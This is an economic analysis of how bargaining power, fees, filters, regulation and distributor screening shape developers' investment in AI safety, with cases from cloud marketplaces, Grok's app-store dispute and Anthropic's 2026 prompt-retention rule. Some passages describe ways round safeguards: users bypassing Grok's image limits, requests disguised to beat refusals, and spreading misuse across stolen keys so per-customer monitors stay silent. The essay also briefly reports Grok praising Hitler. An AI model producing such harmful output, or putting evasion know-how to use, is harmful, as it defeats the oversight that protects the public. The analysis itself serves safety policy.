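Suppose the distributor's only bargaining strength is its outside option, which is to drop the developer's model and earn 40 by selling another. The developer must leave the distributor 40 and can keep the rest, which is 60 without the safeguard and 90 with it. The developer receives the whole gain of 30, so it invests.

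The same is true if the outside option is worth 98. The developer then keeps 2 without the safeguard and 32 with it, or 22 after paying for the safeguard, so it invests. It does so even though it ends up with less than the 25 earned by the developer in the hold-up example, which didn't invest.

An outside option fixes the distributor's income only if it is worth more than the distributor could get by bargaining. A distributor that can bargain for 75 gains nothing by threatening to leave for 40, so the two sides would divide the gain as in the hold-up example. That distributor's outside option would have to be worth more than 97.5, three quarters of 130, to fix its income both with and without the safeguard.

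Large distributors are more likely to have an alternative to a developer's model, because finding or building a replacement has a fixed cost. If that cost is 60 and the replacement earns 10 in each region, a distributor in five regions would lose 10 by switching, while a distributor in ten regions would gain 40.

However, a distributor may be able to earn money elsewhere without leaving. Inderst and Wey distinguish an outside option, which a party takes up when talks end for good, from an inside option, which it can use while talks continue. With an inside option, the two sides divide only what an agreement would add. If the distributor earns 40 from other models during a dispute and takes three quarters of the rest, the developer again gains only 7.5 from the safeguard.

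| Distributor's position | Developer's income without the safeguard | Developer's income with it | Does it invest 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes three quarters of the surplus | 25 | 32.5 | No |
| Receives a fixed 40, its outside option | 60 | 90 | Yes |
| Receives a fixed 98, its outside option | 2 | 32 | Yes |
| Earns 40 during a dispute and takes three quarters of the rest | 15 | 22.5 | No |

Cloud marketplaces probably resemble the last row most closely, because they sell several developers' models and would keep earning from the others during a dispute with one. How serious the hold-up is then depends on the share they take. At 16%, the average marketplace fee for Anthropic in 2025, a developer would keep about 25 of the 30 and readily invest. The risk is that the cloud raises its fee after the developer has invested.

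Inderst and Wey also describe an effect that occurs even when the two sides divide the gain. If AWS dropped Claude, Google and Microsoft would still sell it, and a better Claude would draw more customers away from AWS. Suppose the safeguard improves Claude enough to cut what AWS could earn during a dispute from 40 to 28. An agreement would then add 102, of which Anthropic would get 25.5. This is 10.5 more than it would get without the safeguard, just enough to justify the safeguard's cost.

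This effect is stronger when there are a few large distributors, because a large one would invest more in its alternative, sell more of it, and so lose more to rivals with a better product. The effect disappears if a distributor controls all access to its customers, because they can't buy the better model elsewhere.

Inderst and Wey mostly analyze investment that lowers a supplier's costs, but they show that the results also hold for investment in quality when demand is linear. They caution that total profit still matters when a supplier decides whether to introduce a new product or leave the market. A developer that earns 2 before adding a safeguard may be willing to pay for the safeguard but unable to afford its next model.

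### Evidence from groceries, and the effect on variety

Britain's Competition Commission investigated whether powerful supermarkets had discouraged their suppliers from innovating. Inderst and Wey report that it found strong evidence that large chains got better terms, but neither its own research nor the submissions it received supported the view that innovation had suffered. They acknowledge that this could be because some chains worked closely with their suppliers, or because the damage had not appeared yet. The finding is weaker evidence about safety than about features that customers notice, because a food company can expect shoppers to reward a better product.

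Powerful buyers can also affect which products suppliers offer. Battigalli and colleagues cite Inderst and Shaffer (2007), in which a merged retailer stocks one product in all its shops. Manufacturers expect this and design for average tastes, although two products would suit customers better. Battigalli and colleagues also cite a model by Chen in which a powerful retailer leads a monopolist to offer fewer varieties.

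Cloud marketplaces list many models, so they put little of this pressure on developers. A company that builds one default assistant into an office program or a phone exerts much more. If its customers include both schools and novelists, developers competing for the contract have reason to offer a moderately strict model that suits neither very well. This could make the strictest models less common, but it could also remove the most permissive ones, which might benefit the public.

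### When application companies can add safety themselves

In the examples so far, only the developer could make the product safer. But a bookkeeping company can also train a model further on its own invoices or add its own checks. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies how a developer and its customers share this work. The customers are application companies that compete with one another, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. The model has four steps, and everyone knows the results of the earlier ones:

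1. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training, which benefits every application company.
2. Each company bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each company decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The companies decide how much to sell.

The last step is Cournot competition, in which companies choose quantities and prices adjust until customers buy everything on offer. Company *i*'s price is 1 − *q*ᵢ − γ*Q*, where *q*ᵢ is the quantity it sells, *Q* is the total quantity its rivals sell, and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). A company that lowers its costs can sell more and take customers from its rivals.

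Safety matters to the companies because accidents cost them money. Each sale costs a company *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β, where *n* is the amount of safety data the developer has used in training and *k* is the amount the company has added. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the developer's general data suits each company's work less well than the company's own data does. The parameter *b* measures how much preventable accidents cost the company, β measures how quickly more data prevents them, and *a* covers all other costs.

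Each company wants a total level of safety *K* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the price of its data and *A* measures how much its profit rises when its costs fall. If the developer has supplied less than *K*, the company adds the difference; otherwise it adds nothing.

In the bargaining, the developer recovers its running costs and gets a share φ of what the model is worth to each company. This share is its bargaining power. Suppose there are *m* companies, the developer's data costs λ*p*, and each company pays a flat fee. The developer then chooses the smaller of two amounts:

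- *n*s = (*m*φρλ/λ*p*)^(1/(1−ρ)), which applies while the companies are also adding data, so that the developer's work mainly saves them money.
- *n*b = (*m*φρβ*bA*/λ*p*)^(1/(1+ρβ)), which applies once the companies have stopped adding data, so that more work by the developer means fewer accidents.

It never goes below 1, the level of safety the model has without extra training.

Suppose there are 40 companies, ρ is ½, β is 1, all data costs 1 per unit, and *bA* is 100. Each company then wants a total of 10.

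| Developer's share of the gain | Developer's data | Its value to each company | Data each company adds | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 25% | 25 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 80% | 137 | 11.7 | 0 | 11.7 |
| 100% | 159 | 12.6 | 0 | 12.6 |

The developer's investment in safety never falls as its bargaining power rises. But total safety depends on that power only when the developer supplies more than the companies would have supplied for themselves, which in this example requires a share above 50%. Below that share, strong buyers affect who does the safety work but not the total amount of safety.

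Leaving the work to the buyers can still be wasteful. At a share of 25%, the developer spends 24 (its first unit is free) and the 40 companies spend 200 between them. The developer could supply the same safety alone for 99. The extra work would cost it 75 and save the companies 200, but it would receive only a quarter of that saving, or 50, so it leaves the work to them.

Together, the companies would gladly pay the developer more to do this research. But the developer invests before bargaining over fees, and no single company would pay for the research because each saves only 5. Tsoy identifies this as a collective-action problem. A trade association or a very large buyer might solve it by paying for the research in advance. Buyer power could then increase the developer's investment, though Tsoy does not model this.

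### Fees and competition between application companies

The type of fee matters too. Under Tsoy's flat fee, a company pays the running cost of its tokens plus a fixed sum. If the developer instead charges a markup on each token, a higher fee raises the company's cost per sale, so the company sells less and loses customers to rivals. In the example, with γ at 0.5, each extra dollar of fees reduces the company's profit by about $1.30. The developer therefore gains less from bargaining and, at a share of 25%, cuts its data from 25 to about 15. The companies make up the difference, so total safety stays at 10.

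Most frontier developers charge business customers by the token, which by this argument gives them less reason to invest in safety than a flat fee would. When neither side has reached its limit, as in this example, the effect is on costs rather than safety.

Competition between application companies reduces their profits, so each has less to gain from preventing accidents. But it also lets a company with fewer accidents take customers from its rivals. Suppose two companies each want a total safety level of 10 when their products are unrelated. That level falls to 9.2 when γ is two thirds, then rises to 9.4 as the products become almost identical.

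Adding companies also has a mixed effect. Each one sells less and wants less safety, but the developer can spread its research over more customers. With γ at 0.5, the developer's share at 25% and the market size fixed, total safety falls from 26.5 with two companies to 10 with 40 companies and 8.0 with 70, then rises very slightly to 8.1 with 200.

Tsoy finds that competing companies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit. In the example with 40 companies, about 93 cents of every dollar a company gains by reducing its accident costs comes from its rivals. If the companies could coordinate, they would choose a safety level of only 2.7 instead of 10. Counting customers' benefit from lower prices, the best level would still be only 9. These figures leave out the harm that accidents do to customers. Tsoy extends the model to include that harm and finds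 that it can raise or lower the best level. Extra safety spending reduces the harm from each sale, but it also lowers companies' costs, so they sell more, and every sale carries some risk that training can't remove. The best level rises if training can prevent most of the harm.

Tsoy's main model has only one developer. Tsoy also sketches an extension with several, in which rivals or open-weight models give the companies a better alternative. This lowers the fees they pay but doesn't change how much the developer invests. The same thing happens in the last row of the earlier table, where the distributor's income from other models lowers the developer's total but not the quarter it keeps of any gain. The extension assumes that switching is costly. If companies could switch freely, competition would eliminate the developers' profits, leaving them no money for safety research.

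### Agreeing on shares in advance

Hold-up arises because the buyer bargains after the developer has invested. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models the opposite order, in which a developer and a specialist company agree how to divide the revenue before the developer builds a general model. The specialist then decides whether to improve the model for its own field, sell it unchanged or not use it.

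Even a specialist that could dictate the terms may then give the developer a large share of the revenue. Suppose revenue rises in proportion to quality, each side's cost is proportional to the square of the improvement it makes, and the same improvement costs the specialist four times as much as the developer. The specialist would earn the most by giving the developer 43% of the revenue. It would earn more than twice as much as it would by keeping everything, because a developer with no share would do no work.

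This model is about performance, but the same reasoning applies to safety that customers will pay for. A distributor that can commit to its fee before the developer invests has reason to limit that fee. A multi-year contract with a fixed percentage would therefore reduce hold-up more than one the cloud provider could reopen every year.

### Minimum safety standards

A regulator could set a minimum level of safety for the developer, for the application companies, or for both. In Tsoy's model, none of these rules reduces total safety. Suppose the share is 25% and a rule makes the developer use at least 64 units of data, which gives each company's product 8 units of safety. Each company then adds 2 units of safety instead of 5, so total safety is still 10, but its total cost falls from 224 to 143. If the rule instead requires total safety of 12 in every finished product, each company adds 7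 and the developer still supplies 25 units of data.

Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. A very strict rule could also make the model unprofitable, in which case companies would stop using it or the developer would leave the market. A government could instead subsidise safety data. As long as the companies are adding their own safety data, subsidising them raises total safety, whereas subsidising the developer mostly shifts the work from the companies to the developer.

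Tsoy also considers making the developer legally responsible for accidents. If the law only moves some existing liability from the companies to the developer, the developer charges higher fees to compensate and safety doesn't change. If the law creates new liability, the developer gains more from preventing accidents, but the business becomes less profitable, so investment could fall if training can't prevent most of the accidents.

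A weak standard looks more dangerous in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). Suppose each unit of safety adds 20 to revenue, which a developer and an application company split equally, and each side's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 5, for a total of 10, and earns 75 after costs. If a rule requires the application company to bring total safety to at least 8, the developer can add nothing and leave the company to add all 8. The developer then earns 80, the company earns 16, and total safety falls from 10 to 8.

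Rules for both sides can prevent this. If the developer must supply at least 6 and the finished product must reach 12, each side adds 6 and earns 84. Both do better than they would without regulation, because each can count on the other to do its part.

Tsoy's model has no such backfiring. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining, of which bargaining seems particularly important. Tsoy's developer can charge more for a model that saves companies the cost of meeting the standard. In the example from Laufer and colleagues, the developer gets half the revenue however much the company has to spend, so it gains nothing by reducing that cost. Tsoy's result is more likely for frontier developers, because they usually set their own prices and can charge more for a better model. Backfiring is a greater risk where a developer and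 its partner have fixed their revenue shares in advance, which also protects against hold-up.

### What carries over to external safety

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk and covers only accidents that become steadily rarer with more training data. It also assumes that application companies know how much safety the developer has supplied when they bargain over the fee. If they can't tell, a safer AI model won't bring the developer a higher fee, and the developer has to rely on its reputation.

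Total profit then matters again, even if the developer keeps all of any gain. In the earlier example, customers had a 5% chance each quarter of discovering that a promised safeguard was missing, and the developer needed a margin of 11 cents on a price of 56 cents to have reason to keep its promise. A marketplace fee of 16% would take 9 of those 11 cents, so the developer would have to charge more for its promise to stay credible.

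The results about bargaining power mostly don't apply to external safety. In Tsoy's formulas, companies and developers invest in safety because accidents cost the companies money. If a model helps a criminal harm a stranger and nobody sues or fines the company, *b* is zero, and safety stays at its starting level of 1 however the two sides divide the surplus. The results would apply if the company faced a fine or lawsuit, but only for harms that a court or regulator could trace.

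Application companies also can't make up for a developer's missing external safeguards the way Tsoy's companies add their own data. A bookkeeping company can stop its own assistant from discussing weapons, but a terrorist can use the same model through another application. Because the developer's safeguards are much harder to replace, total external safety is more likely to fall when the developer cuts them.

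Bargaining power has the opposite effect on a safeguard that customers dislike, because a developer that keeps all of any gain also bears all of any loss. Suppose that storing prompts to detect misuse costs the developer 10 and drives away enough customers to cut the joint surplus from 100 to 95. A developer that receives a quarter of the surplus loses 11.25 (10 plus a quarter of 5), while one whose distributor receives a fixed 40 loses 15 (10 plus all of the 5). If both were willing to give up to 12 to protect the public, only the developer with the quarter share would store the prompts, although it was the one that refused to pay for the safeguard that customers wanted.

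## What do cloud marketplaces, API marketplaces and app stores do about safety in practice?

A distributor can promote safety by refusing to sell dangerous models, showing customers which models are safer, or adding its own safeguards. It can also leave safety to others and present all its models as interchangeable. Distributors have done some of each, but they have done more to protect customers from offensive or faulty output than to protect other people from customers who want to do harm.

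### What the clouds check before listing a model

Microsoft Foundry is the service through which Azure customers buy AI models. Microsoft sells some of these models itself, including OpenAI's, and says it has evaluated them against its own standards for responsible AI. It lists others, including Anthropic's, as other companies' products and says it has not evaluated them. It tells customers to run their own safety tests on both kinds.

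A model's class depends on who sells it, so it is a poor guide to safety. Claude is in the unevaluated class, although Anthropic got the best overall grade from the Future of Life Institute. Microsoft itself sells models from DeepSeek and xAI, and both developers got an F.

Microsoft scans the best-known models for malware, hidden backdoors and tampering, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*. Microsoft also said that its staff had attacked DeepSeek's R1 model to find weaknesses before listing it in January 2025, nine days after R1's release. If the original R1 was as easy to misuse as the updated version that American government staff later tested, Microsoft either missed the problem or listed the model anyway.

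Microsoft has been more cautious at least once. In the summer of 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler on X, Microsoft reportedly kept xAI's new Grok 4 in a limited preview while it tested the model. It put Grok 4 on general sale that September. The delay cost xAI some sales, but Microsoft was responding to an incident that millions of people had already read about.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all published rules for handling dangerous capabilities in models they develop themselves. None of them appears to have published a level of danger above which it would refuse to list another developer's model.

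### Microsoft's safety ranking

In June 2025, *Verdict*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Microsoft would start ranking the models it offers by safety, as it already did by quality, cost and speed, and Microsoft launched the ranking that month. Liu (2025), in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, described it as a way to make safety "a first-class criterion". A chart plots each model's safety against its quality, so a hospital, for example, can look for the safest model that is good enough for its work.

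The ranking uses HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests about hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and several other subjects. Models that comply with fewer of these requests rank higher.

Microsoft kept the ranking, but ten months later it was still a preview, which Microsoft doesn't recommend for production use. Microsoft calls the score an "attack success rate", but it sends HarmBench's requests without any of the tricks people use to get around safeguards. Suppose model A complies with 2% of plain requests and 90% of disguised ones, while model B complies with 5% and 10%. Microsoft would rank A as safer, although B would be much harder for a determined criminal to misuse.

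A separate ranking measures a model's knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that could help someone cause mass harm, with a higher score counted as worse. But Microsoft's quality score includes tests of chemistry and other sciences, where more knowledge counts as better. A vaccine laboratory would probably want a model that scored high on both. Because the first ranking measures knowledge, it can't show whether a model would give dangerous information to a terrorist.

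Customers can at least find the main safety ranking easily. An older version of Foundry's catalogue shows the top three models for safety next to the leaders for quality, cost and performance. When OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came first for quality in early 2026, Visual Studio Magazine's *Shortly After Debut, GPT-5.3-codex Dominates Microsoft Foundry AI Model Leaderboard* (2026) called quality "perhaps the most important metric".

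Microsoft could test whether customers act on the safety scores by comparing a model's sales before and after its score appeared, or by varying how prominently it displays the score. It doesn't appear to have published results from either kind of test. Amazon and Google give customers tools for testing models, but neither appears to rank the models it sells by safety.

### Filters that work on every model

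All three clouds also offer filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Amazon's filter covers hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attempts to override the model's instructions, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Customers choose how strict it is and can add their own topics, such as investment advice. They can also use it on models hosted outside Amazon, according to AWS's *Use Guardrails for safeguarding generative AI applications*.

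Microsoft applies its filter by default to nearly all the models it sells directly, and customers need Microsoft's approval to turn it off. Google lets customers adjust Gemini's filters and sells a separate filter, Model Armor, that works with any model.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry | Google's model platform (long called Vertex AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety threshold for other developers' models | Apparently none | Apparently none; Microsoft evaluates only models it sells itself | Apparently none |
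| Main subjects of the filter | Hate, insults, sex, violence, misconduct, attacks on the model | Hate, sex, violence, self-harm, attacks on the model | Hate, harassment, sex, dangerous content, attacks on the model |
| Who decides whether to use it | The customer | On by default for models Microsoft sells; Microsoft must approve turning it off | The customer, for most subjects |
| Public ranking by safety | Apparently none | Yes, as a preview | Apparently none |

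A filter that covers the same harm as a developer's own safeguard makes the safeguard less valuable. Suppose one model produces abusive text in 100 of every 10,000 conversations and a safer model does so in 10. A filter that catches 90% of the abuse reduces these figures to 10 and 1. Choosing the safer model then prevents 9 failures instead of 90, so a customer will pay about a tenth as much for the difference. The filter leaves customers better protected but gives developers less reason to compete on this kind of safety.

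Microsoft says its default filter does not target content about cybersecurity, biological security or chemical security, so the developer's own safeguards may be the only protection against harms in those areas. A customer who sees that the filter is on might assume that every model in the catalogue is about equally safe and choose the cheapest. If that model is also the most likely to explain how to culture a virus, the filter has made this weakness easier to overlook.

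Amazon lets customers choose whether to use its filter, so the filter mainly serves those who want protection from their own users or from the model's mistakes. A school has good reason to turn it on to keep pupils away from violent content, while a criminal who opens his own Bedrock account can leave it off. Microsoft's approval process makes misuse somewhat harder, but only for the subjects its filter covers.

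Switching models within one catalogue can also change which safeguards apply. In May 2026 Microsoft advised customers to set up their own filtering for Claude because Foundry had none built in for it. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that Anthropic runs Claude itself, even on Microsoft's computers, and applies its own safety systems. A bookkeeping company that moved from GPT to Claude would therefore have lost Microsoft's default filter and come under Anthropic's monitoring instead. If it moved to an open-weight model on its own servers, it would have no filtering or monitoring unless it added them itself.

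### Sorting and routing on API marketplaces

When Microsoft began selling Claude, it promoted Foundry as "a single place to use any model". API marketplaces go further, because their software can choose where to send each request.

A customer who asks OpenRouter for an open-weight model can usually get it from several hosts. By default, OpenRouter chooses randomly among the hosts that are working reliably, and each host's chance of getting the request is inversely proportional to the square of its price. Two hosts that both charge $1 would each get half the requests. If one raises its price to $1.20 to pay for a safety filter, its share falls to about 41%. If the customer sorts hosts strictly by price, the more expensive host's share falls to zero.

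Customers can also sort hosts by speed or response time, but not by safety. They can exclude hosts that store prompts, which protects their own confidential files but takes business from any host that keeps prompts to detect misuse.

OpenRouter also has an automatic router that analyzes each prompt and picks a model that should answer it well. Such a router could unintentionally put strict models at a disadvantage. If it learns from users' reactions, and users dislike refusals, it will send borderline requests to whichever model refuses least.

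OpenRouter does address safety in one respect. Some models require moderation, and OpenRouter can reject a request that fails the check. It also shows customers which models require moderation, which helps them find or avoid those models.

### Apple, Google and Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images without their consent. In a letter published by Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, three Democratic senators demanded that Apple and Google remove both X and Grok from their app stores until Elon Musk dealt with the problem.

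The senators pointed out that Apple's own rules banned such content. According to iDrop News' *Is Apple’s ‘Safe’ App Store a Myth?*, they also argued that ignoring it would undermine Apple's claim that its store is safe, which is its main justification for controlling which apps iPhone users can install.

Apple said little in public at the time. Its actions became public in April, when NBC News obtained a letter from Apple to the senators. Apple had found that both apps broke its rules, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. The developers then submitted updated versions. Apple decided that X had largely fixed its problems but rejected the Grok update and warned that it might remove the app, as MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) reported. Apple accepted a second Grok update after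 further changes, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

Both apps stayed in Apple's store throughout the controversy. X first limited some of Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, then said Grok would stop editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Users could easily get around some of the changes, according to MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026).

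Google's response is less clear. Its store bans apps that claim to undress people, but X and Grok stayed available there. Google doesn't appear to have published anything like Apple's letter, so it may have made similar threats in private or done nothing.

Apple's rejection of the first update is good evidence that it demanded more than xAI had offered. How much Apple contributed to the final result is less clear, because regulators in several countries were also investigating, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. Because Apple made its threat privately, it warned only xAI. A public removal would have shown all developers that they could lose access to iPhone users if their safeguards were weak.

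Apple and Google have gone further against a smaller company. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, both removed the social network Parler from their stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it. Removing X would have angered many more users, as well as Elon Musk, one of the world's richest men. His companies were already suing Apple for allegedly favouring ChatGPT, and would surely have cited a ban on Grok as further evidence of favouritism.

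### When does screening pay?

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) analyses when a platform has reason to block harmful sellers. The platform loses its fee on every sale it blocks, so it screens sellers only if it expects a harmful seller to cost it more than the fee.

Suppose a marketplace sells AI apps. A safe app's maker gains $10 from each sale before paying the marketplace, and the app harms nobody. A harmful app's maker gains $12, but each sale does $30 of harm on average, and the maker has no money to pay damages. The marketplace can't tell the two apart without investigating, so it charges both $10 a sale, the most that the safe maker will pay. Blocking a harmful sale makes society $18 better off on average, before counting the cost of screening. The marketplace's own gain depends on how much of the harm it has to bear.

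| Share of the harm that the marketplace bears | Its gain from blocking one harmful sale |
|---|---|
| None | −$10 |
| One third | $0 |
| Half | $5 |
| 93% | $18 |
| All | $20 |

Courts can make the marketplace bear the harm by ordering it to pay damages. Customers can have the same effect if they worry about the harm and know how well the marketplace screens, because they will pay less for apps from one that screens badly. If customers take half the harm into account and courts impose no liability, the marketplace gains $5 from blocking a harmful sale, the same as if it were liable for half. If the marketplace bears all the harm, it screens slightly too much, because it ignores the $2 that the maker of the harmful app would have kept.

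A distributor therefore has some reason to screen for private safety even without liability. For external safety, the first row of the table applies to the distributor unless a court or regulator intervenes.

Even when customers bear all the harm, they may not be able to tell how carefully a distributor screens. Hua and Spier show that liability is still useful in that case, because the distributor could otherwise cut its screening without customers noticing. Microsoft's customers can see which models it hasn't evaluated, but they would find it harder to tell how thoroughly it evaluated the others.

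A marketplace has less reason to screen products if its screening makes mistakes. If it blocks a safe app by accident, it loses $10 and prevents no harm. Similarly, a cloud that removed every model capable of advanced biology would lose its fees from vaccine laboratories as well as from the rare criminal.

Liability can sometimes keep harmful apps out without the marketplace investigating anyone. If the maker of the harmful app expected to pay $9 in damages on each sale, it would gain only $3, less than the $10 fee, so it would stay away. Frontier developers have enough money to pay for ordinary accidents but not for a catastrophe, so it is less important for distributors to screen for ordinary accidents.

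The higher a distributor's commission, the more revenue it loses by removing a product. On a $100 sale, an app store charging a 30% commission earns $30, while OpenRouter earns about $5. If the sale would cost either distributor an average of $10 in damages and lost business, blocking it would leave OpenRouter about $5 better off and the app store $20 worse off.

Competition between developers can reduce the revenue an app store loses when it removes an app. Suppose 100,000 people subscribe to Grok through their iPhones at $30 a month, and Apple keeps 30%, or $900,000 a month. If Apple removed Grok and 80% of its subscribers switched to a similarly priced chatbot through Apple's store, Apple would lose $180,000 a month. Apple therefore loses less revenue by enforcing its rules when customers regard several chatbots as good substitutes. This calculation doesn't include the lawsuits and political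 trouble that removing Grok might bring.

Hua and Spier also consider competition between platforms. When competition is fierce, platforms may screen too much to attract users. This result assumes that users dislike the harmful sellers. If customers come to an API marketplace for permissive models, competition would push it to screen less.

### Visible offences and catastrophic risks

Grok's images appeared in public, their victims could complain, and everyone knew which product had made them. If someone uses a model to learn how to make a pathogen, a distributor may collect its fees for years before anyone is harmed, and investigators may never find out which model the person used.

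Liability wouldn't fully solve this problem. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million a year. A distributor that could pay at most $500 billion would expect to lose only $5 million a year. If the model earned it $50 million a year in fees, the distributor would still profit from keeping the model on sale.

There seems to be no public case of a distributor refusing a frontier model because it might help someone build a biological weapon or might escape its developer's control. Microsoft's rankings come closest to addressing these risks, since they cover both requests about weapons and knowledge that could help make them. But the rankings only inform customers, and Microsoft still sells models that score badly.

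On Foundry, the clearest restriction on a dangerous capability came from a developer. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find security flaws in other companies' software, and Microsoft told customers that access was "granted solely at Anthropic's discretion". Customers also had to sign in through Microsoft's identity service instead of using an ordinary access key, which is easier to steal or share. In late November 2026, Anthropic still listed the newer Mythos models as having limited availability. Microsoft doesn't evaluate models it lists as other companies' products, so it is unclear what would have stopped a less cautious developer from offering the same capability to every Azure customer.

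## What happens when large customers object to a safety measure?

In 2026 Anthropic had two public disputes with large customers over safety rules. Banks, law firms and other businesses objected when it began storing their prompts, and within months it designed a way for them to keep the data themselves. The US military objected to limits on what it could do with Claude. Anthropic refused to drop the last two limits, and the government barred its agencies and defence contractors from dealing with the company.

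### Why Anthropic began to store prompts

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anyone can buy Fable, but only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic said it would keep every prompt and answer from these models for 30 days, wherever customers bought them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that this rule overrode earlier zero data retention agreements. Anthropic promised to log any staff access to the stored data.

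The purpose of storing requests was to catch misuse that no single request reveals. Suppose a thief steals a bank's access key and uses Claude to plan a break-in at another company, in 40 requests spread over a month. An automated check finds something slightly suspicious in 20% of the thief's requests and 1% of ordinary ones. The developer couldn't investigate every suspicious request, because nearly all would be innocent. But if it stores all 40 and raises an alarm when at least five look suspicious, it catches the thief about 92% of the time. It also wrongly flags about 1 in 20,000 accounts that sent 40 ordinary requests. If the developer must delete the requests after every ten, the same rule catches the thief only about 12% of the time.

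The example shows why it matters how long data is stored, but not why the period should be 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argued only for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time".

Some customers welcomed the rule. Hacker News' *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* reproduces endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe, although Anthropic presumably chose which customers to quote. Many regulated businesses understood the reason for the rule but couldn't accept it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that these businesses would have had to tell all their own customers about a new holder of their data and rewrite contracts. Some also work under rules about who may see privileged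 legal papers or drug-safety reports. A law firm would have faced these problems even if nobody at Anthropic opened its files.

### What the rule cost Anthropic

Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report that its rule requiring data logs would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

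Anthropic had already limited the damage by exempting a new version of Opus, another of its leading models, from the data retention policy. Businesses were still unhappy, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six versions of Fable and Mythos and none of Opus. Anthropic says it lists models whose abilities are a substantial step up from earlier ones and would make misuse more dangerous, so the exemption makes sense if Opus is less useful to attackers. But it was also convenient for Anthropic, because a bank that refused to use Fable could buy Opus and remain a customer.

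On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it was testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests but sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, without the prompts or answers. So OpenAI, too, had concluded that a developer needs to examine requests together, but it offered businesses a way to allow this without handing over their data.

Anthropic acknowledged in its stock-market filing that it may have lost customers because of the retention rule, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, by thezvi's calculation, down from about 147% in the second. Some of that slowdown would have happened anyway, since it is hard for a company to more than double its sales two quarters in a row. Stronger rivals probably account for part of the remaining slowdown.

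### Was the replacement a retreat?

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts. It began to introduce an early version on 23 November. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, describes how it works:

1. The customer must still keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but it stores them itself and holds the encryption keys.
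2. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud company, occasionally scans the stored data for about 15 minutes, looking for signs of a sophisticated attack.
3. If it finds any, the customer receives an alert with details of the conversations and decides what to do.
4. Anthropic also receives an alert, but can't see the conversations.

Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible businesses use Fable internally with no stored data. During that period, it could rely only on checks that examine requests as they arrive.

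| Arrangement | Who holds the prompts | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June rule | Anthropic, for 30 days | Alerts, and the prompts if staff need to investigate |
| Anthropic's temporary exemption, from September | Nobody | Whatever its real-time checks detect |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, for 30 days | An alert without the prompts |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI with keys the customer controls | A narrow safety signal without the prompts |

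The trade press treated the September announcement as a retreat. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, wrote that Anthropic was "backing away" from its requirement. That is a fair description of the temporary exemption, in which Anthropic gave up the protection it had called essential a few weeks earlier.

The permanent system gives up much less. It keeps the 30 days of data and the automated search for patterns, and it may protect more companies than the June rule did. Suppose thieves steal a key from each of 100 regulated companies. If 30 companies refuse the June rule and use an unmonitored model instead, and the rule catches 90% of the thefts at the other 70, it catches 63 thefts. A replacement that detects only 75% of thefts would catch 75 if all 100 companies accepted it.

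However, the new system has weaknesses that the June rule didn't. A thief with keys stolen from eight companies might send five requests through each, too few for any one company to raise the alarm. A developer that held all the data might connect the eight accounts, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have said whether the new system can do this across companies. Customers also have to investigate the alerts. A large bank has staff on duty all night, but a small law firm may not read an alert until Monday. If the customer is planning the attack, the alert lets it know that it has been detected. Anthropic would still know something was wrong, but it would have to decide, without seeing the evidence, whether to cut the customer off.

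For established companies whose main risk is a stolen key, the new system therefore looks like a less burdensome way to get much the same result. It would work poorly for monitoring customers that Anthropic has reason to distrust, so its effectiveness depends heavily on how carefully Anthropic decides who is eligible.

### Why a compromise was possible

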